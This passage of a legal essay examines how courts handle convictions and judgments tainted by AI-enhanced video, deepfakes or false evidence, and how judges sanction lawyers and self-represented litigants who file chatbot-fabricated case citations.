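The test is easier to meet when the government withheld evidence. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors had withheld a statement in which John Brady's accomplice admitted doing the actual killing. The U.S. Supreme Court held that withholding evidence favorable to the defense violates due process if the evidence is material, even if the prosecutor acted in good faith. Bot Mutiny reports that Gabriel Horcasitas, whose sentence the Arizona court vacated over the AI video of his victim, had already received a second trial because prosecutors withheld text messages from the victim's phone before the first.

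Under *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), withheld evidence is "material" if there is a reasonable probability that the result would have been different had the defense received it, the same standard as in *Strickland*. New Orleans police had kept back inconsistent eyewitness statements and signs that their informant might be the murderer. The Court considered all the withheld evidence together, including its value for attacking the police investigation. A defendant who meets this standard need not also pass a harmless-error test. If a police technician kept back the original footage, the robbery defendant could therefore use the 30 percent figure to argue that the footage was material, and he would have a fair chance of succeeding.

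*Kyles* also made prosecutors responsible for learning what the police and others acting on the government's behalf know. It is less clear whether this includes what a software company knows. If the police hired the company to enhance this particular video, and its engineers knew that the program invents facial features in dark footage, the argument for counting their knowledge is strong. If the police merely bought a license, the argument is weaker. Defense lawyers can improve their position by asking early for details of the software. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to hand over details of the facial recognition system that had led police to a robbery suspect.

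The law is most favorable to a defendant when the prosecutor knowingly let the jury hear something false. In *Napue v. Illinois* (1959), a witness at a murder trial denied being promised anything for testifying, and the prosecutor, who had made him a promise, did not correct him. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction, and it applied the same rule in *Glossip v. Oklahoma*. Oklahoma had sentenced Richard Glossip to death for a killing that Justin Sneed, the main witness against him, carried out. Sneed gave a false explanation of why he had taken lithium, and the state's attorney general conceded that the prosecution had knowingly failed to correct it.

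The U.S. Supreme Court's *Glossip v. Oklahoma* (2025) requires a new trial if the false testimony could "in any reasonable likelihood" have affected the jury's judgment. Ordinarily this means the prosecution must prove the falsehood harmless beyond a reasonable doubt, as under *Chapman*. The vote was five to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Glossip v. Oklahoma*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed that prosecutors had violated due process but would have let the state court choose the remedy, according to The Federal Docket's *Glossip v. United States (U.S. Supreme Court, February 2025)*.

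If the officer told the jury that the camera had recorded a face that AI software had actually produced, a prosecutor who knew the police had used the software also knew that this testimony was false. It does not help much that the prosecutor sincerely believed the face was accurate. The state could not then prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the video did not matter, and the robbery defendant should get a new trial.

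Prisoners raising these constitutional claims in federal court generally have one year to file from the day they could have learned the facts with reasonable diligence, which can be decades after the verdict. State prisoners must usually go through the state courts first. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether state prisoners must also meet the *Brecht* test when they complain of knowingly false testimony.

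### When nobody knew

Software errors will often be innocent, because neither the officer who runs an enhancement program nor the prosecutor can usually tell which details it recovered and which it made up.

Hawaiʻi's highest court faced a similar problem in the Granillo case. At his 1990 trial for kidnapping and sexual assault, an FBI agent testified that a hair from Granillo's car was consistent with the complainant's, and that fibers on her clothing were consistent with his car seat and carpet. In 2017 the Justice Department told county prosecutors that the agent had overstated the hair evidence. One court found the error harmless beyond a reasonable doubt. An appeals court applied the new-evidence test and also ruled against Granillo, because it thought the hair evidence only duplicated the fiber evidence.

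In *Granillo v. State of Hawaiʻi*, Justice Todd Eddins (2026) rejected both approaches and ordered a new trial. He reasoned that science had shown that what the jury heard was "untrue - not new", so the court should treat it as false evidence even though nobody had known it was false. He found the fiber testimony false as well. He then asked whether there was a reasonable possibility that the false evidence had contributed to the conviction, a test that is met if a single juror might have voted differently. The robbery defendant would easily meet it.

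Courthouse News' *Hawaii Supreme Court grants new trial in Maui man's 1990 rape conviction* reports that Eddins rejected the harmless-error test because he equated it with the right-anyway reading. *Sullivan*, however, uses the influence reading. Justice Lisa Ginoza, concurring at the Hawaiʻi Supreme Court (2026), kept the harmless-error test and still concluded that Granillo should have a new trial.

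The ruling rests on Hawaiʻi's constitution, so courts elsewhere don't have to follow it. A Texas judge has written that the U.S. Supreme Court has "never held" that unknowingly using false evidence violates due process. The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court majority said that *Glossip* involved a prosecutor who knew the evidence was false, and did not settle what happens when a whole branch of forensic science is discredited. Texas courts have accepted some claims of unknowing use since 2009, but in an opinion included in a *Supplemental Appendix* (2025) filed with the U.S. Supreme Court, a judge urged colleagues to reexamine that case law. The prisoner in that case had argued that the state crime laboratory's later view of a semen test undermined its employees' testimony.

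California is more generous, because its law on false evidence applies whether or not the prosecution knew the evidence was false. In July 2026 a California appeals court granted a convicted murderer's habeas petition because of a paramedic's testimony that the victim had gunshot wounds to the head and chest. The autopsy report, which the jury never saw, recorded only one entry point, according to California Courts Newsroom's *Convicted Killer Due Habeas Relief on False Evidence Claims* (2026).

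Federal courts can also decide that discredited expert testimony made the whole trial fundamentally unfair. Sotomayor cites *Han Tak Lee v. Houtzdale SCI* (2015), in which an appeals court upheld relief for a prisoner convicted on outdated fire science, because the state could not point to ample other evidence. The robbery defendant would probably fail on this ground, since prosecutors still have the shop assistant and the car.

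### Civil judgments and fraud on the court

Losing parties in civil cases have less time. Rule 60(b)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers new evidence that the party could not have found "with reasonable diligence" in time to ask for a new trial (OpenJurist, *28 USC Appendix Rule 60*). Courts apply much the same test as under Rule 33, including that the evidence would probably change the result. Rule 60(b)(3) covers fraud, misrepresentation or misconduct by the opposing party. The losing party must generally prove the fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a standard between "more likely than not" and "beyond a reasonable doubt", and show that it prevented a fair presentation of the case. Several appeals courts do not require proof that the result would have been different.

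Both grounds are subject to the one-year limit. The business partner with the fake voicemail has a good claim if he proves the forgery after ten months, but usually has none after fourteen. Calling the claim something else rarely helps, because judges look at its substance. The D.C. Circuit (2026) upheld a ruling against Patrick Lenz, who had attacked a 2008 judgment under Rule 60(b)(6), the catch-all ground with no fixed deadline. The lower court had treated his motion as an ordinary fraud claim and found it too late.

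The exception is *fraud on the court*, which Rule 60(d)(3) preserves without any time limit. In the leading case, *Hazel-Atlas Glass v. Hartford-Empire* (1944), Hartford-Empire had wanted a patent on a glassmaking machine, so its lawyers and officials wrote an article praising the invention and arranged for a union leader to publish it under his own name. A federal appeals court quoted the article when it upheld the patent in 1932. Hazel-Atlas, the losing company, paid Hartford a million dollars and didn't get clear proof of the scheme until about nine years after the ruling.

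The Supreme Court ordered the lower court to set the judgment aside, in effect without requiring Hazel-Atlas to show prejudice or diligence. It refused to consider whether the article had been the main reason for the 1932 ruling, because Hartford had thought it important enough to fake. It also excused Hazel-Atlas for not investigating harder, since the fraud had harmed the public as well as one company.

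Later courts have kept the exception narrow. Go Syfert's page of citations to *Geo. P. Reintjes Co. v. Riley Stoker Corp*, a 1995 decision, shows that other courts have repeated its warning that "garden-variety fraud" is not enough. In *Esposito v. New York*, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont noted that a witness's perjury, discovered later, does not qualify. Usually a lawyer or another officer of the court must have taken part. A litigant who fakes a voicemail and lies to her own lawyer about it has therefore committed ordinary fraud, which cannot undo the judgment after a year.

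A judgment can stay open to challenge longer when the winner innocently relied on forged evidence than when the winner forged it. In a case before the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Oregon, a motion came too late to rely on fraud by a party or on new evidence, but in time to rely on fraud by third parties, which falls under Rule 60(b)(6) and must be raised within a "reasonable time". If a stranger had forged the voicemail and the woman had believed it, a court following that approach could reopen her judgment after fourteen months. *Esposito* supports the opposite result, because the New York court applied the one-year limit to a late claim based on new evidence, whatever the party called it.

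Invented citations found after the appeal deadline fall under different parts of Rule 60. The Supreme Court held in *Kemp v. United States* (2022) that a judge's own legal error is a "mistake" under Rule 60(b)(1), so the losing party has at most a year to seek relief on that ground. If a lawyer invented the case deliberately, it may be fraud on the court. Most lawyers caught with invented citations were only careless, but the federal appeals court for Ohio and neighboring states held in *Demjanjuk v. Petrovsky* (1993) that reckless disregard for the truth can be enough. A lawyer who files a chatbot's cases without opening any of them, after so many public warnings, is arguably reckless.

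### One video, six kinds of fault

The table applies these rules to the sharpened face. The criminal rows assume a federal trial. In the civil rows, the shop sues the man for the stolen money and offers a video to which the shop itself added the face.

| Who was at fault | Test | Time limit | Likely result at 85 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor knew the jury was hearing a falsehood (*Napue*) | Prosecution must prove it harmless beyond a reasonable doubt | Usually one year from when the defendant could have learned the facts | New trial |
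| Police withheld the original file (*Brady*, *Kyles*) | Reasonable probability of a different result with the file | Same | Close, and better for the defendant if the file discredits other evidence |
| Vendor's tool erred and nobody knew (Rule 33) | Acquittal likely at a new trial | Three years from the verdict | Conviction stands |
| Private witness fabricated the video (Rule 33) | Usually the same | Three years from the verdict | Conviction stands, unless the forger was also a key witness |
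| Civil party fabricated it (Rule 60(b)(3)) | Clear and convincing proof of fraud that prevented a fair presentation | One year from the judgment | New trial in many courts |
| Civil party's lawyer took part (Rule 60(d)(3)) | Clear and convincing proof of fraud on the court | None | Judgment set aside |

The man in the third row is just as likely to be innocent as the man in the first. The law treats them differently partly to deter prosecutors from dishonesty, which they can control, unlike a software company's mistakes. Another reason is that a state that cheated has a weak claim to finality. Neither reason is much help to a prisoner whose conviction rests on a face that a program made up.

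The difference also gives officials a reason not to look for errors. If a police department tests its enhancement software and records the failures, prosecutors must disclose those records, so a department can avoid disclosure by never testing. *Kyles* requires prosecutors to learn what the police know, but not to run new tests. Hawaiʻi's rule removes the advantage of not testing, because a defendant there does not have to show that anyone knew the evidence was false.

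### New proof about an old exhibit

The camera's original file, if found after judgment, is an easy case of newly discovered evidence. What counts as new is less clear when the jury saw the exhibit, the defense had a copy, and only the means of showing it was false came later.

Courts are strict with defendants who already had access to the evidence. Keith Cimera, who had managed a check-cashing store, won a new trial based on account numbers on the backs of five fraudulent checks. In *United States v. Cimera* (2006), the appeals court reversed that order because he could have found the numbers before trial. Anderson's supposedly new evidence was only his own interpretation of what two witnesses had said at his trial. By the same logic, a defense expert who re-examines the same video with the same tools has not found new evidence.

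*United States v. Owen* (2007) is a greater danger to victims of deepfakes. Owen's codefendant in a marijuana case used his right not to testify at their trial, then made statements at his own sentencing that seemed to clear Owen. The trial judge granted Owen a new trial, but the appeals court reversed because Owen had known all along what the codefendant could say. A defendant whose face or voice has been faked also knows from the start that the recording is false. Prosecutors could argue that he has discovered no new evidence, only a way to prove what he already knew. Courts should reject that argument and treat the proof of forgery as the new evidence, because his knowledge was useless without it.

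*Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes *State v. Amyda*, an Iowa Supreme Court case in which a woman identified the defendant in a video of sexual abuse by a distinctive tattoo on his hand. Police never found the device that made the video or established the file's history. The court upheld the conviction because the defense had pointed to deepfakes in general but had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. If another defendant lost on that ground and a later test showed that the video was fake, it would be unfair to fault him for not producing the proof earlier.

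Courts have already faced this problem with forensic evidence. Charles McCrory's 1985 murder trial in Alabama centered on a dentist's testimony that McCrory's teeth had left marks on his wife's body. The dentist later fully recanted, and two other experts testified that the injury was not a human bite. Justice Sotomayor used the case to explain why claims based on discredited forensic testimony fit badly into laws about new evidence, and each of her reasons also applies to AI.

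Science changes gradually, so it is hard to say when a prisoner should have discovered the change. McCrory had filed a petition in 2002, before the scientific consensus had formed, and a premature claim can block a later one. A prisoner who files a claim based on a weak deepfake detector in 2026 could likewise be blocked from filing another when a good detector arrives in 2029. Alabama's courts also dismissed the new testimony as mere impeachment, and prosecutors could describe a forensic expert's attack on an AI-enhanced video in the same way. Finally, discrediting old evidence, for example by proving that software drew the robber's face, does not prove that the defendant is innocent.

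The Alabama court even reasoned that jurors could have made their own comparison of the marks and the mold of McCrory's teeth. A prosecutor in the robbery case could likewise argue that jurors could have compared the defendant with the original blurry image. The argument is poor in both cases, because the jurors learned what they were looking at from the expert or the software.

McCrory finally won in federal court on 21 September 2026. Judge Austin Huffaker vacated his conviction, called bite-mark analysis "rank speculation", and gave the state six months to retry or release him, according to *Prosecutors Want to Keep a Man in Prison for His Wife’s Murder* (Segura and Smith, 2026). Alabama asked the judge to reconsider, and a month later McCrory was still in prison. By contrast, prosecutors did not oppose the ruling that freed Ervin Harris of a 1975 rape conviction by an Alabama jury. *Judge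 overturns 1975 conviction of Alabama man* (Oladeji, 2026) reports that a state judge set the conviction aside in June 2026 after hearing about modern research on eyewitness memory. Harris had already served 42 years. His case was also stronger on the facts, because the victim said her attacker spoke clearly and drove a car, but Harris has a severe speech impediment and, according to the evidence, could not drive.

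### Laws for changed science

Some states have written rules for this situation. Sotomayor listed six, starting with Texas, which created article 11.073 of its Code of Criminal Procedure in 2013. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 344* lets a prisoner rely on scientific evidence that was unavailable at trial or that contradicts what the state used. He must show that he could not have found it with reasonable diligence, that it would be admissible today, and that he more likely than not would not have been convicted if it had been presented at trial. In judging diligence, the court considers whether the scientific knowledge or method has changed since the trial or, for a repeat application, since the last one. A prisoner who applied before the science changed can therefore apply again.

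The law immediately helped Neal Robbins, who had been convicted of killing a child. The medical examiner in his case could no longer stand by her testimony about the cause of death. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals (2014) granted the relief it had refused three years earlier, noting that his second application relied on the new statute and contained no new facts. In 2015 the legislature clarified that the law also covers changes in the testifying expert's own knowledge.

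Article 11.073 should work for some AI evidence. Suppose the maker of an image generator releases a tool that reads the hidden watermark in the generator's images, and the tool finds that watermark in a trial exhibit. The method did not exist at trial, and the finding concerns this exhibit, not deepfakes in general. A general-purpose detector's score is less promising because such detectors have done poorly on real-world fakes, and a judge might not admit the score.

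But the statute would not help the robbery defendant. With an 85 or even a 70 percent chance of conviction, he cannot show that he would more likely than not have gone free. In 2018, the Texas court gave Steven Chaney relief from a 1987 murder conviction because the bite-mark evidence was the "linchpin" of the case and the rest of the evidence was weak. Changed-science laws settle what counts as new, but defendants must still prove that the result would have been different.

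Litigants may also offer AI output as new evidence. David Sands pleaded guilty to a cocaine charge in Tennessee in 2014. In 2025 he tried to withdraw the plea, arguing that a Google map and "AI assistance" showed that the alleged sale took place more than 1,000 feet from a school. The courts refused because he was about ten years late, the remedy he chose generally does not cover guilty pleas, and his conviction had nothing to do with a school zone, according to WGNS's *Tennessee Appeals Court Rejects Google Maps and AI Evidence*. A chatbot's reading of a public map would probably not have counted as new, for the same reason as Cimera's checks.

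### When innocence is the only argument left

A prisoner who has missed every deadline can still argue that he is innocent. Lloyd Schlup was on death row in Missouri for taking part in the murder of a fellow inmate, although a prison video showed him in the dining hall at about the time of the stabbing. In *Schlup v. Delo* (1995), the Supreme Court held that a federal court may hear an otherwise late constitutional claim from a prisoner who has new, reliable evidence of innocence. He must show that, more likely than not, no reasonable juror who knew all the evidence would convict him. *McQuiggin v. Perkins* (2013) extended this exception to the one-year deadline for federal habeas petitions.

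The *Schlup* exception only allows a federal court to hear a claim that would otherwise be procedurally barred. The prisoner must still show a constitutional violation, such as withheld evidence, which is hard to do when a software error deceived everyone. In *Herrera v. Collins* (1993), Leonel Herrera argued that Texas could not execute him because new statements showed that his dead brother had killed the police officers. The Court held that innocence alone is not grounds for federal habeas relief. It assumed, without deciding, that a truly persuasive showing of innocence might stop an execution, but said the threshold would be "extraordinarily high". It found that Herrera had not come close to meeting it, and Texas executed him four months later.

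State courts can be more open to these claims. Louisiana, for example, lets prisoners seek relief for factual innocence. Its supreme court set out a framework for judging such claims in 2026, and judges consider all the relevant evidence at the second step, according to Criminal Legal News' *Louisiana Supreme Court Announces Framework Governing Factual Innocence Claims*. For a prisoner convicted almost entirely on a cloned voice, proof of the cloning could satisfy even a strict innocence test, because a reasonable juror would have nothing left to rely on. The robbery defendant could not meet such a test while the shop assistant stands by the identification.

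## Punishing the lawyer while the result stands

A court can still punish the lawyer who caused an error when the affected party has no way left to reopen the case. Sanctions are for misconduct, so they depend on what the lawyer did and knew, whereas a court cancels a ruling because the result is unreliable or unfair, which depends on how the error affected the decision. Courts can do either without the other, and AI cases already include examples of both, neither, and each alone.

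| | Court punished the lawyer | Court did not punish the lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Court ordered the decision made again | *Payne*, Georgia: six-month suspension for the prosecutor and a new order on the motion | *Kjoller*, California: no sanction, but a new bail hearing |
| Court left the decision alone | *Noland*, California: $10,000 fine, and the client still lost | *LYC*, England: an "unsatisfactory" explanation from the prosecutor, and the prosecution went on |

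### Where the power to punish comes from

In federal civil cases, judges usually punish lawyers under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who signs a court paper certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. A lawyer who cites an invented case without looking it up has broken that promise. The penalty may be no heavier than needed to deter the lawyer, and others in the same position, from doing the same. Judges can order training, a fine payable to the court or, in some circumstances, payment of the opponent's legal fees.

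An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw the filing. A judge acting without a request does not have to allow that time, so some appeals courts require something close to bad faith before the judge can penalize the lawyer.

Courts also have an inherent power to punish abuse of their proceedings. In *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991), the Supreme Court let a judge use it to make a businessman pay nearly $1 million in legal fees for his bad-faith efforts to block the sale of a television station. *Goodyear Tire v. Haeger* (2017) limited such awards to fees that the misconduct caused. Someone claiming compensation must therefore show what difference the fake citations made, as in a harmless-error dispute. A court can still fine a lawyer for citations that made no difference.

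State courts have similar rules, and any court can refer a lawyer to the licensing authority, which can suspend or disbar.

### From a training course to a suspension

In *Mata*, Castel punished the lawyers mainly for standing by the fake cases. After the airline's lawyers said they could not find the decisions, he ordered copies. Steven Schwartz, who had done the research, got the text from ChatGPT, and Peter LoDuca, who had signed the brief, filed it. Castel wrote that the matter would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem then. Besides the $5,000 fine, he made them write to every judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. He dismissed their client's claim the same day because Mata had sued after the two-year deadline in the treaty on international air travel.

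Lawyers who make one mistake and admit it usually receive lighter sanctions. In May 2026 a federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and set up checking procedures at her firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). The same week a California federal judge fined a lawyer $1,001, as Mealey's *Attorney Hit With $1,001 Sanction, CLE For Fake Citations* (2026) reports. The judge probably chose that amount because California lawyers must report most sanctions of $1,000 or more to the state bar.

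Fines of a few thousand dollars are common, and judges set them according to each lawyer's responsibility. In Kansas, the lawyer who took the blame for ChatGPT's citations in a patent case paid $5,000 and lost his admission to the court, while two colleagues paid $3,000 each (Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*, 2026). A Delaware magistrate judge fined two lawyers but not their local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

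The fine was heavier in *Noland*, an employee's appeal in a wage dispute, because 21 of the 23 case quotations in her lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. The lawyer said he had written the draft himself, asked ChatGPT to improve it, and filed it without rereading it. The appeals court fined him $10,000 and sent its opinion to the state bar. It also examined the employee's arguments, found no merit in them, and affirmed the judgment against her. The fabrications gave her no grounds to challenge the trial judge's ruling because they appeared in a brief filed after it.

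Lawyers who cite fake cases often argue that real cases support the same point. In Guam Courts' *Decision and Order Imposing Sanctions* (2026), a lawyer called his errors "distractions" from legally sound arguments. That defense can preserve a ruling, because an appeals court may affirm on other grounds, but it does not protect the lawyer from punishment. The *Noland* court held that finding the real authority was counsel's job, and the Ninth Circuit adopted the point in *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026).

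*Lnu* is the most detailed appellate opinion on the subject. Mike Singh Sethi and William Rounds, of an immigration firm in California, represented a family seeking asylum. Their opening brief cited two nonexistent cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". Sethi later told the court that these were typographical errors for two real cases with similar names, but those cases did not support his points either. At oral argument Rounds said three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded that it was possible. Unlicensed law graduates had written the briefs, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases.

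A lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing a false citation, whatever its source, and the judges stressed that they were not punishing the use of AI. They fined each man $2,500, suspended both from practicing before the court for six months and made them send the order to all their current clients. They said a prompt admission might have earned a lighter penalty. They inferred that the two men knew their explanation was false, relying partly on *Campos and Munoz*, the dog-custody case. The court in that case had reasoned that a lawyer who does not read cases runs an inherent risk of citing fake ones.

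The clients in *Lnu* had won seven months before the sanctions, when the same court granted their petition to review the decision denying them asylum. In *Campos and Munoz*, the court fined Bonar but left her side's victory in place, so her cousin kept the dog.

Dishonesty also explains many of the other suspensions. *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer's license* (Mach, 2026) reports that an Ontario lawyer temporarily lost her license after lying about her use of ChatGPT. In November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended Arleesha Wilson indefinitely. She had answered a federal judge's request for four missing cases with 1,395 pages of other material, and she admitted using AI only when he questioned her. *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (Court News Ohio, 2026) reports that she had also neglected several clients, so her suspension is a poor guide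 to the penalty for fake citations alone.

A suspension in one court can lead to suspension in others. After Sethi's suspension in *Lnu*, the Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026) barred him from the immigration courts for the same six months. For an immigration lawyer, that is a far heavier loss than $2,500. Sethi argued that it would hurt his clients, but the board found the claim too vague.

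### Prosecutors

A private lawyer's fake citation usually puts a client's money or claim at risk, while a prosecutor's can keep somebody in jail. Even so, courts have been inconsistent about punishing prosecutors, and the Georgia suspension in *Payne* is one of the harsher penalties.

In Nevada County, California, public defender Thomas Angell and the nonprofit Civil Rights Corps found false citations and quotations in four of the district attorney's briefs. In one, prosecutors misread the state constitution when arguing that Angell's client, Kjoller, should stay in jail until trial. District attorney Jesse Wilson admitted that AI had caused errors in one brief, though not in Kjoller's, and blamed other errors on people. According to ABA Journal's *1 prosecution brief had AI hallucinations, but other issues were human error*, the state appeals court twice refused to impose sanctions, including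 $23,000 for the time spent finding the errors, but ordered a new bail hearing. Kjoller's lawyers then asked the California Supreme Court for an investigation.

The new hearing was the right remedy for Kjoller because a person held on a misreading of the constitution suffers the same harm whether a human or an AI wrote the brief. The hearing could not change his later conviction for illegally possessing firearms, which a jury based on evidence at trial. But the refusal to award fees left the defense to pay for checking the state's work. If that happens often, public defenders with heavy caseloads will check less.

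The English case concerned a decision to prosecute rather than a brief. In April 2026, Ravinder Dhillon of the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, decided to continue prosecuting a boy accused of raping his seven-year-old sister when he was 11. In her written reasons, she cited *R v J*, supposedly a 2024 appeal decision, three times. The boy's lawyers received those reasons on 7 October, 13 days before the High Court heard his challenge, and discovered that *R v J* did not exist. Dhillon said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real 2009 decision on the criminal responsibility of children. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) notes that the judgment does not mention AI. The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI summary in an internet search.

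In *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions* [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin), the judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", but when they asked whether it mattered to the outcome, they wrote, "Our firm answer is no." Rose (2026) explains in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the boy's barrister accepted that the real question was whether the principles credited to *R v J* were wrong in law, and the judges had already rejected her criticisms of them.

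This applies the right-anyway reading of harmless error to a prosecutor's judgment call. Asking what Dhillon would have decided on the right law would probably give the same answer, because she was mistaken only about where the principles came from. The boy also still faced a trial, where a youth court would decide on evidence.

The judges announced no action against Dhillon. In June 2025, in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey*, the High Court had warned that lawyers must check research from AI, including research done by others, and that penalties could range from a public admonishment to contempt proceedings or referral to the police. Another judge had already accepted an apology from the CPS for two fake cases in extradition appeals. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* found no sign that this judge had applied the *Ayinde* guidance either. Leaving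 the prosecution in place was defensible, but it did not settle whether the CPS had checked its work properly, and the court could have made a finding on that with little extra effort.

American judges have sometimes explicitly considered a government lawyer's position of trust when choosing a sanction. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal court found that Rudy Renfer, a former federal prosecutor defending the government in a civil suit, had knowingly filed a brief with fabricated quotations. The court said his position and lack of candor would ordinarily justify a serious sanction, but limited the sanction to a public reprimand because of the professional consequences he had already suffered.

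### When the client loses the case

The harshest sanctions fall on the client. The leading authority is *Link v. Wabash Railroad* (1962). A driver's suit over a collision with a train had been pending for six years when his lawyer missed a pretrial conference, and the judge dismissed it. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by four votes to three. Justice John Marshall Harlan reasoned that Link had freely chosen his lawyer and could not escape the consequences of the lawyer's acts. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, thought it unjust for a person to lose a claim because of a lawyer's fault the person knew nothing about.

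Harlan's rule prevents a party from delaying a case through its lawyer and then disowning him. Harlan also pointed out that the client could sue the lawyer for malpractice, but Wilson's record in Ohio shows that such a suit can be worth little. A couple won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her over a botched roofing dispute that did not involve AI. By her disciplinary hearing in March 2026, she had not paid any of the penalties courts had ordered.

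*Link* permits dismissal but does not require it. Many federal courts weigh factors like those in *Poulis v. State Farm* (1984), a Pennsylvania case, including the client's personal responsibility, the harm to the other side, whether a lighter penalty would work and whether the claim has merit. Rule 11 forbids fining a represented client for the lawyer's bad legal arguments, so it would be strange if judges could routinely impose the much harsher penalty of dismissing the client's claim.

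The best reason for dismissal is that the client took part in the misconduct. In *Couvrette*, an Oregon lawsuit, the plaintiffs' briefs contained invented authorities, and the defendants had repeatedly pointed this out. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed the claims for good because the evidence suggested that one plaintiff, a "serial self-represented litigator", had taken part. The judge also fined the lead lawyer $15,500 under a formula from the state appeals court, at $500 for each of 15 invented cases and $1,000 for each of eight invented quotations. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* adds that the filings broke other rules, including one on length.

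*Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, in New York, depended more on the lawyer's conduct. When ordered to correct his filings, Steven Feldman kept submitting new ones that also contained fake citations. Ars Technica's *Lawyer sets new standard for abuse of AI; judge tosses case* (2026) describes one with florid prose about ancient libraries and Ray Bradbury's *Fahrenheit 451*. In February 2026 Judge Katherine Polk Failla entered a default judgment against his client, so the other side won without a trial. According to National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026), she said she did not oppose using AI but had to take a stand against a lawyer who repeatedly filed false citations. In October she ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed him, after he gave them the "runaround" (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation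 Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).

Under *Link* the default judgment is probably sound, because lighter measures had failed and the other side was paying for each round of litigation. But nobody tested the winning side's claims at trial, so such a sanction can produce a result that may not match the facts or the law, which is the problem reversal is supposed to fix. A judge who is fed up with a lawyer can usually remove him instead and give the client a month to find another.

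Striking a brief can have nearly the same effect less visibly. In Nevada in January 2026, a federal judge struck a response with AI errors and then granted the motions it had opposed (Mealey's, *Judge Strikes Brief, Sanctions Attorney For AI Errors* (2026)). If the judge first checked that the motions were justified under real law, the client lost nothing that a proper brief could have saved, but otherwise the client lost by default.

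Dismissal makes least sense when both sides are at fault. In June 2026 Judge Sharion Aycock of the federal court in northern Mississippi found that lawyers for the plaintiff and the defendant had each filed AI-generated papers without checking them. Ferra.ru's *Судья отменил дело и оштрафовал адвокатов с двух сторон из-за использования ИИ* (2026), relaying a Gizmodo report, lists fines of $1,000 to $3,500 for all four lawyers and a two-year ban from the court for one lawyer on each side. Accounts of the outcome differ, with Ferra.ru reporting that she ended the lawsuit and Amir (2026), in *This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario*, reporting that she removed lawyers. Removing them is the better remedy, because ending a lawsuit gives a win to a defendant whose lawyers were also at fault.

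### People without lawyers

Rule 11 also binds people who represent themselves, although what counts as a reasonable inquiry depends on the circumstances. They have no law license to lose, so judges mostly choose among warnings, orders to pay costs, limits on future filings and, as in *Mendones*, dismissal. The ban on fining clients for bad legal arguments protects only people who have lawyers, so a tenant without one can be fined for filing a chatbot's false citations.

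Courts' responses to fabricated citations vary widely. In December 2025 the English Court of Appeal cleared a mother in a family case of any intention to mislead, although she had cited nonexistent authorities both in her main argument and in her request that a judge step aside (Law Society of Ireland, *London court absolves mother after AI use*, 2025). In August 2026 a California appeals court ordered a husband and wife who had relied on nonexistent authorities and fabricated quotations to pay the other side's legal fees for the whole appeal, leaving the trial court to set the amount (California Courts Newsroom, *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations*, 2026).

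A warning for the first offense is sensible, because many of these litigants do not know that a chatbot can invent a case. After a warning, the opponent's expenses deserve more weight. A landlord or former spouse who has to pay a lawyer to search for nonexistent cases loses just as much money when an amateur cited them.

### Whether sanctions deter

Three years of well-publicized fines have not stopped the problem. In February 2025 Lee knew of two or three British cases and expected them to become rarer as the technology improved. By October 2026 he knew of 100, of which 64 percent involved people without lawyers and 18 percent involved lawyers or their firms.

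The American figures allow a rough test of whether sanctions deter lawyers. Sanctions threaten the careers of lawyers but not of people who represent themselves, so if they deterred strongly, the lawyers' count should have grown much more slowly. Langham's counts for 2026 stop on 27 July. Projected over the full year, the lawyers' total is about 2.2 times the 2025 figure and the self-represented total is about 2.3 times. The difference is too small to be good evidence of deterrence.

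But the test is crude. Nobody knows how many filings in either group used AI, and if lawyers adopted it faster, the share of their filings with errors could have fallen while the count rose. Opponents and judges also look harder for fakes than they did in 2023. Cases reach the trackers late. The Delaware fines of November 2026 punished a brief from the year before, so some of the lawyers in the 2026 totals had filed before most of the heavier penalties existed. The counts also leave out lawyers who read about *Flycatcher* and checked every citation.

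The recent fall in Charlotin's quarterly totals is just as hard to interpret. Sanctions may have contributed, but so may better tools, which he credits, or judges no longer writing opinions about a familiar problem. Lee told the Guardian that the British cases he knows of may be only a small part of the total, because many lower-court rulings are unpublished.

Individual cases are discouraging. Besides Feldman's repeated filings, the Ninth Circuit found five more citations to nonexistent cases in briefs Sethi filed in two other appeals. Wilson agreed to pay her $7,500 federal penalty at $250 a month and had paid nothing by the time of her hearing. But courts caught these lawyers more than once, so their cases are weak evidence about the majority who were fined and stopped.

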